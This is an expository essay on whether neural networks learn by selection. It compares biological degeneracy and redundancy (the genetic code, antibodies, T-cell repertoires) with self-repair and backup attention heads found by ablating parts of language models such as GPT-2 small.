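# Degeneracy, redundancy and self-repair as evidence that neural networks learn by selection

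## What do degeneracy, redundancy and selectionist learning mean?

A building's owner can protect the water supply against a pump failure by installing two identical pumps, each able to carry the load alone, or one pump and a roof tank that feeds the taps by gravity. Both arrangements keep the water running when a pump breaks, but only the tank keeps working in a power cut. The tank runs dry after some hours, but it can also hold a reserve for fighting fires, which a pump cannot.

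Biologists call the twin pumps redundant and the pump with its tank degenerate. The biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally defined both terms in a 2001 paper, *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*. Redundancy means that identical elements perform the same function. Degeneracy is the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function, though they may do different things in other circumstances. Edelman and Gally also claimed that selection always produces degenerate systems, whereas engineers plan identical copies. Their claim is relevant to artificial neural networks because language models often keep working when researchers switch off one part, as other parts make up some of the loss. Such networks may therefore learn by something like selection.

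Researchers don't always keep to these definitions. In *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, Tieri, Grignolio and colleagues (2010) use boats to distinguish degeneracy (sails and oars) from redundancy (twin engines), but they also write that degenerate elements give a system "redundant functionality". In *The Hydra Effect*, a study of a language model, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) use "redundancy" for layers that can stand in for one another, whether or not their internal structure is similar.

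The genetic code is the standard example of degeneracy. DNA encodes proteins in three-letter words, and its four letters give 64 possible words. Edelman counts them in *Complexity and language*, an interview recorded in 2005. Three of the words mean "stop", which leaves 61 to encode only 20 amino acids. The third letter often makes no difference. GGA, GGC, GGG and GGT, for example, all encode glycine. With about three words per amino acid, roughly 3 to the power 100 different DNA sequences can encode the same protein of 100 amino acids.

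Antibodies, the proteins with which the immune system recognises foreign molecules, are the other classic case. Many different antibodies can bind the same antigen, which is the name for a molecule that an antibody binds. Edelman's (1972) Nobel lecture, *Antibody Structure and Molecular Immunology*, describes how he and his colleagues purified antibodies by their ability to bind one small molecule and then separated the protein chains on a gel. The lighter chains formed three to five sharp bands, so even antibodies with a common target were a mixture. Two antibodies that share a target may also differ in what else they bind, so they can meet the part of the definition that the twin pumps fail.

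The term "degeneracy", which does not imply decay, entered science through early quantum theory, according to Tieri and colleagues. Physicists call different states of a system degenerate if they have the same energy. Francis Crick borrowed the term for the genetic code in 1955.

### Selection and instruction

In selectionist learning, variants exist first and experience amplifies those that work. The stock of variants is called the repertoire. A clothes shop works this way when it stocks suits in many sizes before anyone walks in, lets customers try them on, and reorders what sells. A tailor also supplies suits that fit, but does so by instruction, cutting each one to the customer's measurements. In learning by instruction, the environment or an error signal specifies the change to be made.

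Immunologists argued for decades over whether instruction or selection produces antibodies. Karl Landsteiner had found that animals make antibodies even against compounds that do not occur in nature. INFLIBNET's *Instruction vs selection theory* explains that this favoured instruction, because cells were unlikely to hold information in advance for every compound a chemist might invent. In 1940 the chemist Linus Pauling proposed that the antigen serves as a template around which the antibody folds into a matching shape. Niels Jerne took the opposite view. *The Immune System*, a chapter of *Without Miracles*, quotes him arguing that an animal can respond to an antigen only if it has made the right kind of antibody before the antigen arrives. Macfarlane Burnet developed this idea into the theory of clonal selection, in which each antibody-producing cell makes one kind of antibody and carries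 it on its surface. An antigen binds to the cells whose antibodies happen to fit it, and those cells multiply.

The two theories could be tested because they made different predictions about the finished molecule. If antigens mould antibodies, the antibodies could all have the same amino acid sequence and differ only in how they fold. If selection acts on antibodies that already exist, their sequences should differ. Chemical analysis found that they do. Edgar Haber then unfolded the binding fragments of antibodies and let them refold with no antigen present, and they regained most of their ability to bind. This showed that the sequence alone determines how an antibody folds.

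Edelman reported that, in experiments on mouse spleens, as many as 1% of the cells could bind a given antigen. Very few of these cells multiplied after immunisation, and those that did had receptors that bound the antigen more tightly. The repertoire was degenerate before the antigen arrived, and selection by the antigen amplified a small part of it.

Edelman spent much of his later career applying the same scheme to the brain. Seth (2014), in *Darwin's neuroscientist*, an obituary by a former colleague, traces variation and selection through both halves of that career. Edelman (1993), in *Neural Darwinism*, describes the resulting theory of neuronal group selection. Selection acts on groups of hundreds to thousands of strongly interconnected neurons. Genes don't fix the wiring exactly, so development gives each animal its own large stock of variant groups, the primary repertoire. Experience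 then strengthens some populations of synapses (the connections between neurons) and weakens others, and the favoured circuits form a secondary repertoire. Two-way signalling between brain areas, which Edelman calls reentry, keeps the separate selections coordinated. Crick mocked the theory as "neural Edelmanism". Because successful groups gain stronger connections but don't reproduce, *Novelty and imitation within the brain*, a paper on evolutionary models of neural activity, places neural Darwinism halfway between ordinary neural adaptation and a full evolutionary search.

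Edelman's group built Darwin III, a simulated creature with a movable eye and a jointed arm, and gave it built-in "values" instead of programming its behaviour. One value amounted to a rule that when the centre of the retina received strong stimulation, the synapses active just before were strengthened. The eye came to track moving objects. Edelman insisted that the strengthening did not depend on any measure of error from an outside observer, a detail of the theory that matters a good deal for artificial networks.

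### How a language model learns

Language models learn from exactly such a measure. A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights, of which a large language model has billions. The model takes in a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. Training usually starts from random weights. The training program compares the model's prediction with the token that really came next and computes a loss, a number that grows as the probability of the right token shrinks. It then calculates, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. These slopes together are the gradient, and each weight takes a small step downhill:

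new weight = old weight − step size × slope

If raising a weight by 0.01 would raise the loss by 0.002, the slope is 0.2. With a step size of 0.1, the program lowers the weight by 0.02. It does the same for every other weight, then repeats the process on many more batches of text. This procedure is called gradient descent. It addresses credit assignment, the problem of working out how much each part contributed to an outcome, by calculating a separate correction for each weight.

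Training a neural network with an error signal appears to be instruction, because the signal specifies the direction and size of every change. The random starting weights complicate this slightly, because they give the network a variety of small, accidental computations before training begins.

"Degenerate" also has another meaning in work on gradient descent. Researchers often picture the loss as the height of a landscape whose map coordinates are the weights. They call a low point degenerate if the weights can move away from it in some direction without changing the loss, at least to a close approximation. For example, if a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, weights of 2 and 3 give the same output as weights of 1 and 6, so the loss stays the same along a whole curve of settings. But neither weight can replace the other, because setting either to zero makes the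 output zero. A network can therefore be degenerate in the landscape sense without having any degenerate parts in Edelman and Gally's sense.

### Parts that add to a running total

Most large language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in a form suited to analyzing a model's individual parts. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer and an MLP layer. The attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, and each head moves information from one position in the text to another. The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron", a simple kind of neural network) processes the vector at each position separately.

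Neither component replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. If z is the stream after a given layer, a the output of that layer's attention heads and m the output of its MLP, then

z = (previous z) + a + m

Elhage and colleagues compare the residual stream to a communication channel because it does no processing itself and every component reads from it and writes to it. A later head's behavior can therefore depend on what an earlier head wrote or did not write.

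At the end, a normalisation step divides the vector by a measure of its size, and a final matrix converts the result into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, with higher logits giving higher probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum if the divisor in the normalisation step is held fixed. Researchers can then calculate how much a particular head adds to a particular token's logit.

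### Removing a part

Ablating a component means removing its output, or replacing it with another value, to see what changes. The simplest replacement is a row of zeros. McGrath and colleagues instead used the same component's outputs on other prompts. They used 15 of these prompts for each test because a single substitute gave noisy results.

Researchers can use ablation to measure a component's direct effect or its total effect. The direct effect is what the component adds to the output score when all other components are held fixed. The total effect is how much the output changes when researchers ablate the component and let all later components respond. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a prompt like those McGrath and colleagues used names the baseball player Honus Wagner and asks for his sport, and the score for "baseball" is 6.

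| Contribution to the score | Intact model | Head A removed, the rest frozen | Head A removed, the rest free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Head B, in a later layer | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Everything else | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Score for "baseball" | 6 | 3 | 5 |

Head A has a direct effect of 3 points, but removing it from the running model causes a loss of only 1 point, because head B makes up the other 2. Researchers call this self-repair, and they call a head like B, which contributes little until the usual head is gone, a backup head. The repair happens within a single forward pass, which is one run of the calculation from input to output, without any retraining or change to the weights.

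If head B had instead relied on information from head A, its contribution might have fallen to 0, leaving a score of 2 and a total effect of 4. McGrath and colleagues thought this was the natural result to expect, because ablation should remove a component's own contribution and perhaps break something downstream as well.

Normalisation can distort the comparison. Removing head A may shrink the residual stream, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and magnifies everything that remains. Some of the score can then come back even if no other head changes what it does. When McGrath and colleagues measured direct effects, they fixed the divisor at its value in the forward pass. This makes each layer's effect on the logits linear, so the separate contributions add up.

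### From a structure to the process that made it

A table like this one shows that something compensated, but not whether head B is a near-copy of head A, like the twin pumps, or does the same job in a different way, like the tank. Only the second would be degeneracy, and so relevant to Edelman and Gally's claim.

Even if selection predicts degeneracy and trained language models show it, their degeneracy is evidence of selection only if it would be less likely under other accounts of training. In the history of antibodies, differences in amino acid sequence met this test because the rival theory did not require them. They were a signature of selection, meaning a feature whose presence is evidence about the process that made the system. For language models, one rival account treats gradient descent as plain instruction. Another attributes backups to the architecture, since any large network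 whose parts all write to one shared total might contain some, however it acquired its weights.

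## Why did Edelman and Gally expect selection to produce degenerate systems?

Edelman and Gally called degeneracy "both necessary for, and an inevitable outcome of, natural selection". These two claims need separate arguments. The first means that a selective system must have degeneracy before selection starts, and the second that selection must produce it. The argument for necessity is older. Edelman took it from immunology, applied it to the brain in 1978 and expanded it in his 1987 book *Neural Darwinism*.

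### Recognising what has never appeared before

A newborn animal doesn't know what it will have to recognise. Edelman calls the world "an unlabeled place full of novelty", and the immune system faces much the same difficulty, since microbes keep evolving after the animal is born. A selective system must therefore already contain some variant that responds at least weakly to whatever it encounters.

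A system cannot prepare by keeping a specialised variant for every possible input, because there are far too many inputs. T cells, for example, are immune cells with receptors that recognise peptides, which are short pieces of protein. Bovier and Mayer (2013), in *Stochastic Modelling of T-Cell-Activation*, cite estimates that T cells should recognise about 10^13 types of peptide with only 10^7 types of receptor. Each type of receptor therefore has to recognise about a million types of peptide on average. *Theories and Quantification of Thymic Selection* reports an estimate that a single T cell responds to between one million and ten million peptides of one common length.

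Breadth of this kind doesn't amount to degeneracy. Ten million receptors could in principle divide the peptides among themselves with no overlap, as postal districts divide a country. But somebody has to draw the boundaries of postal districts, and the body makes its receptors largely at random. To see what random receptors do, suppose a repertoire has N different elements, and each has the same small chance p of responding to a randomly chosen input, independently of the others. One element fails to respond with probability 1 − p, and all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. So

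chance that at least one element responds = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The theorists Perelson and Oster asked for this probability when they wanted to know how large a repertoire must be to have no large holes, as *Augmenting adaptive immunity* (2019) recounts. A realistic value for p comes from *Quantifying T Cell Cross-Reactivity*, which describes a model with the same assumption of a fixed, independent chance for every receptor. When researchers extract the T cells that recognise one particular target from a mouse, they typically count a few hundred among tens of millions. This suggests that p lies between one in a million and one in 100,000. With the higher figure, the formula gives these results:

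| Different receptors (N) | Average number that respond (N × p) | Chance that at least one responds | Chance that at least two respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63.2% | 26.4% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95.0% | 80.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 99.95% |

A random repertoire large enough to miss almost nothing has several different responders for almost every input. Perelson and his colleagues calculated that a million random receptors would miss 0.01% of targets. Under the formula above, that miss rate corresponds to an average of about nine responders per target. *Estimating the Diversity, Completeness, and Cross-Reactivity of the T Cell Repertoire* (Zarnitsyna, Evavold and colleagues, 2013) similarly describes the real repertoire as large, with only a few clones (families of cells with the same receptor) specific for any given antigen.

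Identical copies of a receptor would not make the body more likely to recognise an input. The copies all respond to it or all ignore it, so the chance of a response stays at one in 100,000 however many the body makes. Copies do protect a system if one of them breaks.

Variety isn't enough either, because the elements must also be broad enough to overlap. If each of the 10^7 receptor types recognised exactly one of the 10^13 peptides, p would be 10^−13 and the chance of recognising a random peptide would be about one in a million. *Non-local competition drives both rapid divergence and prolonged stasis*, a paper on how species form, similarly argues that diversity alone cannot explain how selective systems cope with novelty.

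Receptors can't bind too broadly, though. *Quantitative Immunology for Physicists* (Altan-Bonnet, Mora and Walczak, 2019) summarises Burnet's theory of clonal selection as including the removal of young cells whose receptors recognise the body's own molecules. A receptor that binds more molecules is more likely to bind one of the body's own, so raising p eventually shrinks the repertoire.

Edelman applied the argument to groups of neurons. Patton and Parisi (1989), in *Brains, computation, and selection*, a critical review of the 1987 book, quote the book's definition of a degenerate repertoire as one with "a significant number of non-identical variant groups", each able to respond "more or less well" to a given input. The formula is harder to apply to neurons because immunologists can estimate p by counting the cells that bind a target, while the definition gives no comparable figure for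 neuronal groups. The assumption of independence is also weaker in a brain, where neighbouring groups share inputs. If groups tend to succeed and fail together, a repertoire of a given size covers less than the formula predicts, and in the extreme case it covers no more than a set of copies would.

The repertoire argument is sound within those limits, but it concerns the variants that exist before selection acts. The overlap in the table comes from making broad receptors at random, and it would exist even if no antigen ever arrived. Edelman and Gally needed another argument to show that selection *produces* degeneracy.

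### From whole organisms to overlapping genes

Their 2001 argument starts from evolution. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection needs a population of dissimilar individuals, because it can't favour some variants over others unless they differ.
2. Several networks of genes contribute to each trait that affects survival and reproduction.
3. Selection acts on whole organisms, so it cannot assign responsibility for success to particular loci, the positions on a chromosome where genes sit.
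4. Selection therefore keeps gene networks with overlapping contributions, instead of reducing them to one network per trait.

Suppose three different gene networks help a mouse keep warm. They add 4, 3 and 3 units of heat, and a mouse needs 7 units to survive the winter. A mouse with all three has 10 units, so it survives and passes on all three networks, because its survival depends only on the total. If a mutation then disables one of the smaller networks in a descendant, 7 units remain and that mouse survives too. The two smaller networks can stand in for each other, although neither was selected as a spare.

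Edelman and Giulio Tononi (2000) had made much the same case in *Consciousness*, using walking as an example. Selection for a particular way of walking acts at the end of a long chain of events involving many brain structures, muscles and bones. It is likely to modify connections throughout that chain, and the changes will also affect standing and jumping. Edelman and Tononi concluded that well-defined functions are unlikely to belong to separate sets of parts, and that degeneracy is "an unavoidable consequence of selectional mechanisms".

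The difficulty of assigning responsibility to individual parts is the part of the argument that matters most for artificial networks. Gradient descent calculates a separate slope for every weight, which at least appears to provide the part-by-part information that natural selection lacks.

Edelman and Gally drew their evidence from across biology, listing 22 phenomena by Tieri and colleagues' count, from the genetic code to human communication. The closest biological counterpart to an ablation experiment is the gene knockout, in which researchers disable one gene and observe the effect on the organism. Edelman and Gally reported that up to 30% of knockouts had little or no visible effect. They also cited a yeast screen in which researchers deleted more than 500 genes, one per strain, and fewer than half of the deletions slowed growth.

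Deleting a gene can be harmless for several reasons. The organism may have a spare copy of the gene (redundancy), or a different gene may do the same job (degeneracy). Or the gene may be unnecessary in a laboratory dish and matter only in heat, hunger or infection. Counting harmless deletions doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Compensation for a missing gene can also differ in timing from self-repair in a language model, because an organism can adjust as it grows, while a model's later layers compensate within a single forward pass.

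Better support comes from cases where biologists know what compensates. Whitacre (2010) gives two in *Degeneracy*, an opinion paper that develops Edelman and Gally's ideas. Cells can break down glucose by glycolysis or by the pentose phosphate pathway. Either can substitute for the other if necessary, but their overall effects on metabolism differ. One family of yeast genes makes adhesins, proteins that typically play distinct roles during development but can perform one another's functions when the cell changes how much of each it makes. Both cases fit Edelman and Gally's full definition. Whitacre cites evidence that pure redundancy leaves a large proportion of biological robustness unexplained, but he describes the total contribution of degeneracy as unknown.

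### Does the conclusion follow?

Any population under natural selection must contain dissimilar individuals, but this variation does not imply that any one individual has different structures that can do the same job. In a species of beetle, for example, half the population might stay cool by one biochemical route and half by another. The population would contain two structurally different solutions to the same problem, but each beetle would have only one, and a mutation that disabled it would kill the beetle.

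This gap is easy to miss in Edelman's immunological example because all the competing cells live in one body, so variety among them is also variety within the animal. The same is true of neuronal groups in one brain, but not of genes spread across a species or a set of separately trained neural networks. Two networks may perform the same task with different weights or internal dynamics, which is called solution degeneracy, even if neither has any backups inside it. To find degeneracy within a network, researchers have to remove parts of it.

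Edelman and Gally can close the gap with their premise that several gene networks contribute to each trait, but parts that contribute to the same trait need not overlap in function. The heart and lungs both contribute to running, yet neither can replace the other, and an animal that loses either one dies. The cold mouse's three networks could cover for one another because their contributions added up to more than the mouse needed. If they had worked in sequence, each processing the output of the one before, selection would have been just as unable to separate their contributions, but none could have covered for another. The conclusion therefore depends on how the parts combine as well as on how selection works. This matters for transformers, whose components all add their outputs to one residual stream.

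The idea that selection keeps the overlap has another problem. Losing an entirely spare part doesn't harm the organism, so selection neither removes the part nor protects it from mutation. Over many generations, mutations should degrade it. In the mouse example, a lineage could lose one of the 3-unit networks without harm until a colder winter came.

Selection is more likely to preserve a part that also does something else. If one of the heat-producing networks also helps the mouse digest its food, selection will preserve it for the digestion, and the overlap in heating will survive as a by-product. This may be the best repair to the argument, because it explains why the surviving parts should be degenerate and not merely redundant. Selection wouldn't preserve an exact copy for this reason, because the copy does nothing that the original doesn't do.

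Whitacre describes a related route that begins when a gene is accidentally duplicated. The copies are redundant at first, but random mutations then change them in different ways. Each may lose a function that the other retains, so the organism comes to need both, though their other functions still overlap. On this account, chance creates the overlap, and selection acts only later, once losing either gene has become harmful.

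Edelman and Tononi argued more directly that overlap is essential, because without degeneracy almost all mutations in a species would be lethal. But exact copies would also make single mutations survivable, so this argument alone favours spare capacity of any kind. It favours degeneracy in particular only if there is also some reason for the spares to differ, such as that duplicate genes tend to diverge.

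Edelman and Gally can conclude from these points that degeneracy should be common in living things, but not that it is inevitable. Selection on whole organisms tends to tolerate overlap where several parts contribute to the same result, and it tends to preserve the overlapping parts when each also has other functions. Those conditions are common in living things.

### Robustness now and new traits later

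Whitacre's main defence of degeneracy is that it resolves an apparent conflict between robustness and evolvability. A robust organism keeps its important traits when its genes or surroundings change, while an evolvable one can produce new heritable traits for selection to act on. Robustness seems to hinder evolvability because selection cannot act on a mutation that has no visible effect.

Part of the solution lies in what biologists call a neutral network, which is unrelated to neural networks. It is a set of genotypes that produce the same or nearly the same organism and are linked by single mutations. A lineage can move through the set without harm and reach a genotype from which one more mutation has a new and possibly useful effect. Whitacre discusses a simulation of gene regulation by Ciliberti and colleagues in which a search through such a network reached genotypes almost as different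 from one another as randomly chosen ones. A very large number of distinct new phenotypes were easily reachable along the way.

But other researchers had added this kind of neutrality to simulated evolution by hand, and it had done little for evolvability. Whitacre thinks this was because their simulations lacked degeneracy. In earlier simulations of a simple genome and its proteins, he had compared systems built from redundant proteins with systems built from degenerate ones, keeping the sum of protein functions the same. Both kinds of system withstood mutations, but the redundant ones could reach few new phenotypes, while the degenerate ones could reach many.

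According to Whitacre, identical parts also behave identically when conditions change, so it makes no difference which of them is performing the function. Parts that differ somewhat leave the system in different internal states even when its visible behaviour is the same. A later mutation or change of environment can have different effects depending on that internal state.

He also argues that partial overlaps can combine into long chains of compensation. Suppose a hotel's receptionist can wait tables, its waiter can tend the bar and its barman can cook. If the front desk is quiet and the kitchen is short of a cook, the receptionist can move to the dining room, the waiter to the bar and the barman to the kitchen. The receptionist's spare time thus helps the kitchen, even though the receptionist can't cook. A second receptionist with no other skills could help only at the desk. In Whitacre's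 model, agents that can each do two kinds of task pass spare capacity along in this way, while purely redundant agents can help only within their own group.

If anything similar happens in a language model, many components might together compensate for a missing one, with no single component providing most of the compensation.

Whitacre makes a good case that degeneracy is useful, but a weaker one that selection produces it. He compares what systems can do when they are already redundant or degenerate, so his comparison does not test where the degeneracy comes from. In addition, the benefit for evolvability goes to distant descendants, whereas selection acts on differences between organisms alive now.

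Whitacre writes in an appendix that it is not known why degeneracy is so common throughout biology. Besides the route through duplicated genes, he suggests that degeneracy may be the quickest or most likely path to heritable change, or that selection may favour it directly for the robustness it gives. If trained networks have backups because they help, training should favour them when parts are likely to fail. If the backups are a side effect, they should appear even when no part fails during training.

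Zarnitsyna and colleagues' work in immunology is a reason not to assume that every surplus has a purpose. The genome can encode far more kinds of T-cell receptor than any one animal uses. They argue that the existing explanations for this fail, and propose "evolutionary sloppiness" instead.

### Planned copies and selected variants

Edelman and Gally clarified their claim by contrasting evolution with engineering. An engineer usually knows the problem in advance, gives each component one job and removes interactions that don't serve it. If a part's failure would be serious, the engineer adds a copy of that part. Whitacre notes that effects are easier to trace to their causes when each part has only one function. Evolution starts without assigned jobs, and parts interact in whatever ways happen to work. One part may have several functions, and several parts may perform the same function.

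Edelman had used the same contrast against the idea that the brain is a computer. Patton and Parisi quote his remark that the variation in wiring between individual brains "would doom any equivalent parallel computer to produce meaningless output". Artificial neural networks make that contrast less clear than it seemed in 1987. Two networks can start training with quite different random connection strengths and both end up working.

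Edelman and Gally used this contrast in their 2001 paper to make a prediction about machines, writing that degenerate artefacts "necessarily will be selective rather than instructive". The prediction requires that *only* selection produces degeneracy, which is a stronger claim than that selection always produces it. None of the four steps in their argument supports the stronger claim, because they describe only what happens under selection.

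Edelman and Tononi claimed, or came close to claiming, that only selection produces degeneracy when they called it a property of selectional systems that is "as unique as it is essential to their functioning". But in the same passage they mention the degenerate solutions of the Schrödinger equation, which selection did not produce. Physicists may mean something looser by the word, but the example still shows that many-to-one relations between structure and outcome can arise from the mathematics of a system.

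Deliberate design is a more awkward counterexample. A builder who installs both a pump and a roof tank has planned a degenerate water supply. *Design Principles for Neurorobotics*, which takes its account of degeneracy from Edelman and Gally, recommends building robots with subsystems that work differently but overlap in what they can do, so that the robot still functions if one fails. If engineers can follow this advice, degeneracy in an artefact does not have to come from selection.

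A defender could claim more narrowly that although engineers can plan a few overlapping subsystems, perhaps only selection can produce the pervasive, unplanned degeneracy found in cells and brains. This is more plausible, and it fits Whitacre's description of evolved systems as networks in which nobody has assigned the functions. It also reveals an ambiguity in the contrast with engineering, which combines the distinction between planned and unplanned structure with the distinction between instruction and selection as ways of changing a system. The two distinctions coincide for a bridge or a radio, because a designer plans the structure and the builders follow the instructions. Patton and Parisi complain that Edelman's 1987 book never defines "instructionism", and that they could work out its meaning only from the immunological literature. The ambiguity may have been easy to overlook when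 the main examples of instruction were antibody templates and computer programs.

In language model training, the distinction between planned and unplanned structure does not match the one between instruction and selection. No engineer decides which attention head will retrieve the sport that Honus Wagner played, or which head will take over if that one is missing. In that respect the structure is as unplanned as anything in a cell. But the error signal makes the training look like instruction.

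Such a model is therefore a much better test of the prediction than a robot with deliberately varied subsystems. If its backups are degenerate, then either gradient descent is selective in some way that isn't obvious from its equations, or Edelman and Gally were wrong about artefacts.

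## What happens when part of a language model is removed?

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across self-repair while trying to trace how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so they called the task indirect object identification. A simple rule solves it: list the names so far, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

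The model's score was its margin, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 such sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

### The name movers and their backups

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues used a technique called path patching to find which of these 144 heads contribute directly to the answer. They ran the model on a sentence about Mary and John, but replaced one head's direct input to the output with the value that head produced for a sentence containing three unrelated names. They kept the outputs of all the other heads fixed. If the margin dropped, that head had been contributing directly to the answer.

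Three attention heads stood out, numbered 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head). An attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the words so far and takes most of its information from the words with the most weight. These three gave the right name an average weight of 0.59. They also copied whatever they attended to, so Wang and colleagues called them name movers. When the heads were fed a name directly, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads in earlier layers detect the repeated name and steer the name movers away from it.

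Wang and colleagues then knocked out all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any similar heads. They used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This kept the information that a name should come next and removed the information about which name. The margin fell by only 5%.

When Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching on the damaged model, they found that other heads were now writing the right name. They called the strongest eight backup name movers, leaving out heads that already had another role in the task, and acknowledged that the cutoff was arbitrary. Before the knockout, four of these heads had behaved much like name movers, while the other four had attended to the names in different ways. Two further heads, which normally lower the right name's score, lowered it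 less after the knockout, and one began to raise it.

The experiment resembles a gene knockout with no visible effect. Wang and colleagues could inspect every head before and after the damage and see which ones had changed, an advantage over most of the harmless deletions that Edelman and Gally counted.

Wang and colleagues' final map of the task contained 26 heads, including the backups. To test whether it was complete, they removed the same heads from the whole model and from a stripped-down version in which only the 26 heads worked normally. If the map was complete, the removals should have affected both versions equally. They did when the heads were chosen at random or removed one type at a time. But when the researchers searched for the combinations that would make the two versions differ most, they found some for which the margins differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin,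 so the map was evidently incomplete even with its eight backups.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step. This penalizes reliance on any single part. If dropout were the whole explanation, a model trained without it should not repair itself.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. The model has 7 billion parameters in 32 layers and follows the design of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. Their test was also much larger than the one on GPT-2 small. On each of 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated every attention layer and every MLP layer in turn, replacing the layer's output with its outputs on other prompts. Their result shows that self-repair doesn't require dropout, although dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

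For most prompts and most layers, removing the layer did less harm than its direct effect would suggest. In one example, when McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the score of the model's preferred answer. The contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed, and many of the later MLP layers lowered that score less than before. McGrath and colleagues called the increased contribution of the later attention layer the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

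To measure the total response, they added up the changes in direct effect across all later layers:

compensation = change in later attention layers + change in later MLP layers

They then compared this sum with the direct effect of the removed layer. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, compensation restored about 70% of the lost score. For example, if a layer had been adding 2 points, the later layers made up about 1.4 of them and the model lost about 0.6. Early layers didn't follow this pattern because they have almost no direct effect on the output, and the last layers didn't because few layers come after them to compensate.

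McGrath and colleagues also reported that, at layer 23, compensation explained 92% of the variance in the downstream changes. This means that how much the later layers changed closely tracked how much layer 23 had been contributing on each prompt, not that the model recovered 92% of the score.

A response of this kind can arise in two quite different ways, which McGrath and colleagues illustrated with a toy network. A part x passes on its input u, a later part f responds to it, and the output is

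y = x + f

Ablating x sets it to zero. They asked what f would have to do for the output to stay the same. One possibility is erasure, where f = −x, so that the later part cancels whatever x writes. The other is self-repair, where f is 0 as long as x is working and equals u when it is not. If the input is 3, the results are:

| Type of response | Output with x working | Output with x removed |
|---|---|---|
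| Erasure | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Self-repair | 3 + 0 = 3, all from x | 0 + 3 = 3, all from f |

Removing x leaves the output unchanged in both networks, and f rises by 3 points in each. But the later part of the erasing network was already cancelling x, so there was no score to preserve. Its f rises because the cancelling stops once x is removed.

The distinction affects how to read the 70% figure. Suppose x writes 3 points to the output and a later part erases 70% of them. The output is then 0.9 with x and 0 without it. If a backup instead supplies 70% of whatever is missing, the output is 3 with x and 2.1 without it. Compensation is 2.1 points in both networks, or 70% of x's direct effect, but removing x eliminates the first network's output and reduces the second's by only 30%.

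Both kinds of response occurred in the Chinchilla model, and the balance between them shifted with depth. After ablations in the earlier layers, changes in attention played the larger part. By layer 22, the MLP layers predicted the response better, and at layer 23 almost all of it came from MLP layers erasing less. The 92% figure is therefore mainly evidence of reduced erasure and provides little evidence about backup heads. The cases where another attention layer increased its contribution are more relevant to degeneracy.

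McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, each containing many heads, so they could not tell which heads responded or whether the same heads responded every time.

### Parts that matter only after the damage

Wang and colleagues found the backups because they removed all the name movers together. Researchers more often remove one part at a time, or use gradients to estimate what each removal would do. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that these methods can fail completely to distinguish a dormant backup from a part that does nothing.

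Their proof constructs a small example. Let q be 1 while the name movers are working and 0 once they have gone, and let b be 1 while a backup is present and 0 once it has gone. The score for the right answer is

score = q + (1 − q) × b

The formula has no term for a third, irrelevant head, because that head never affects the score. While q is 1, the score is 1 whatever the value of b, so removing either the backup or the irrelevant head changes nothing. Gradients don't distinguish the two heads either, because the slope of the score with respect to b is 1 − q, which is zero. Once the name movers are removed, q is 0 and the score equals b. Removing the backup then lowers the score from 1 to 0, while removing the irrelevant head still changes nothing.

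The same is true of a building where either a pump or a roof tank can supply the taps. While the pump is running, shutting off the tank has no effect at the taps, and neither does shutting off a disused pipe. Someone has to stop the pump first to find out whether the tank or the pipe matters.

Gong and colleagues turned this into a method. They start with a set of heads known to perform a task, then ablate every other head twice, once in the intact model and once with the known set removed. Each head's score is

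growth = size of its effect with the set removed − size of its effect in the intact model

They measure the size of an effect by taking the variance of the ablation's shifts to the logits of all tokens in the vocabulary, giving more weight to tokens to which the intact model assigns higher probability. A shift that is the same for all tokens has zero variance, which is appropriate because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The subtraction is needed because some heads are important whether or not the known set is present, and these would otherwise look like backups.

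They tried the method on GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as the known set, and checked how highly it ranked the eight documented backups among the remaining 141 heads. The score was the chance that a randomly chosen backup would rank above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone in the intact model scored 0.603, and the best of the gradient-based methods that use only the intact model scored 0.665. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers scored 0.758. Ranking heads by the difference between their effects in the two conditions scored 0.941. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros, averages, outputs from other prompts or random noise gave scores between 0.941 and 0.974, so the result hardly depended on the type of ablation.

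The ranking is good but far from perfect. Four of the eight documented backups were among the top eight heads, and six were in the top 20.

Gong and colleagues also scored 0.93, compared with the earlier 0.665, using only the intact model. They looked for heads whose outputs grew and shrank with those of the name movers from prompt to prompt. This doesn't contradict their proof, which concerns perfectly dormant backups and methods that examine each head on its own. Real backups are not perfectly dormant. Head 10.6, for example, adds 0.07 to the margin in the intact model and 0.21 after the name movers are removed.

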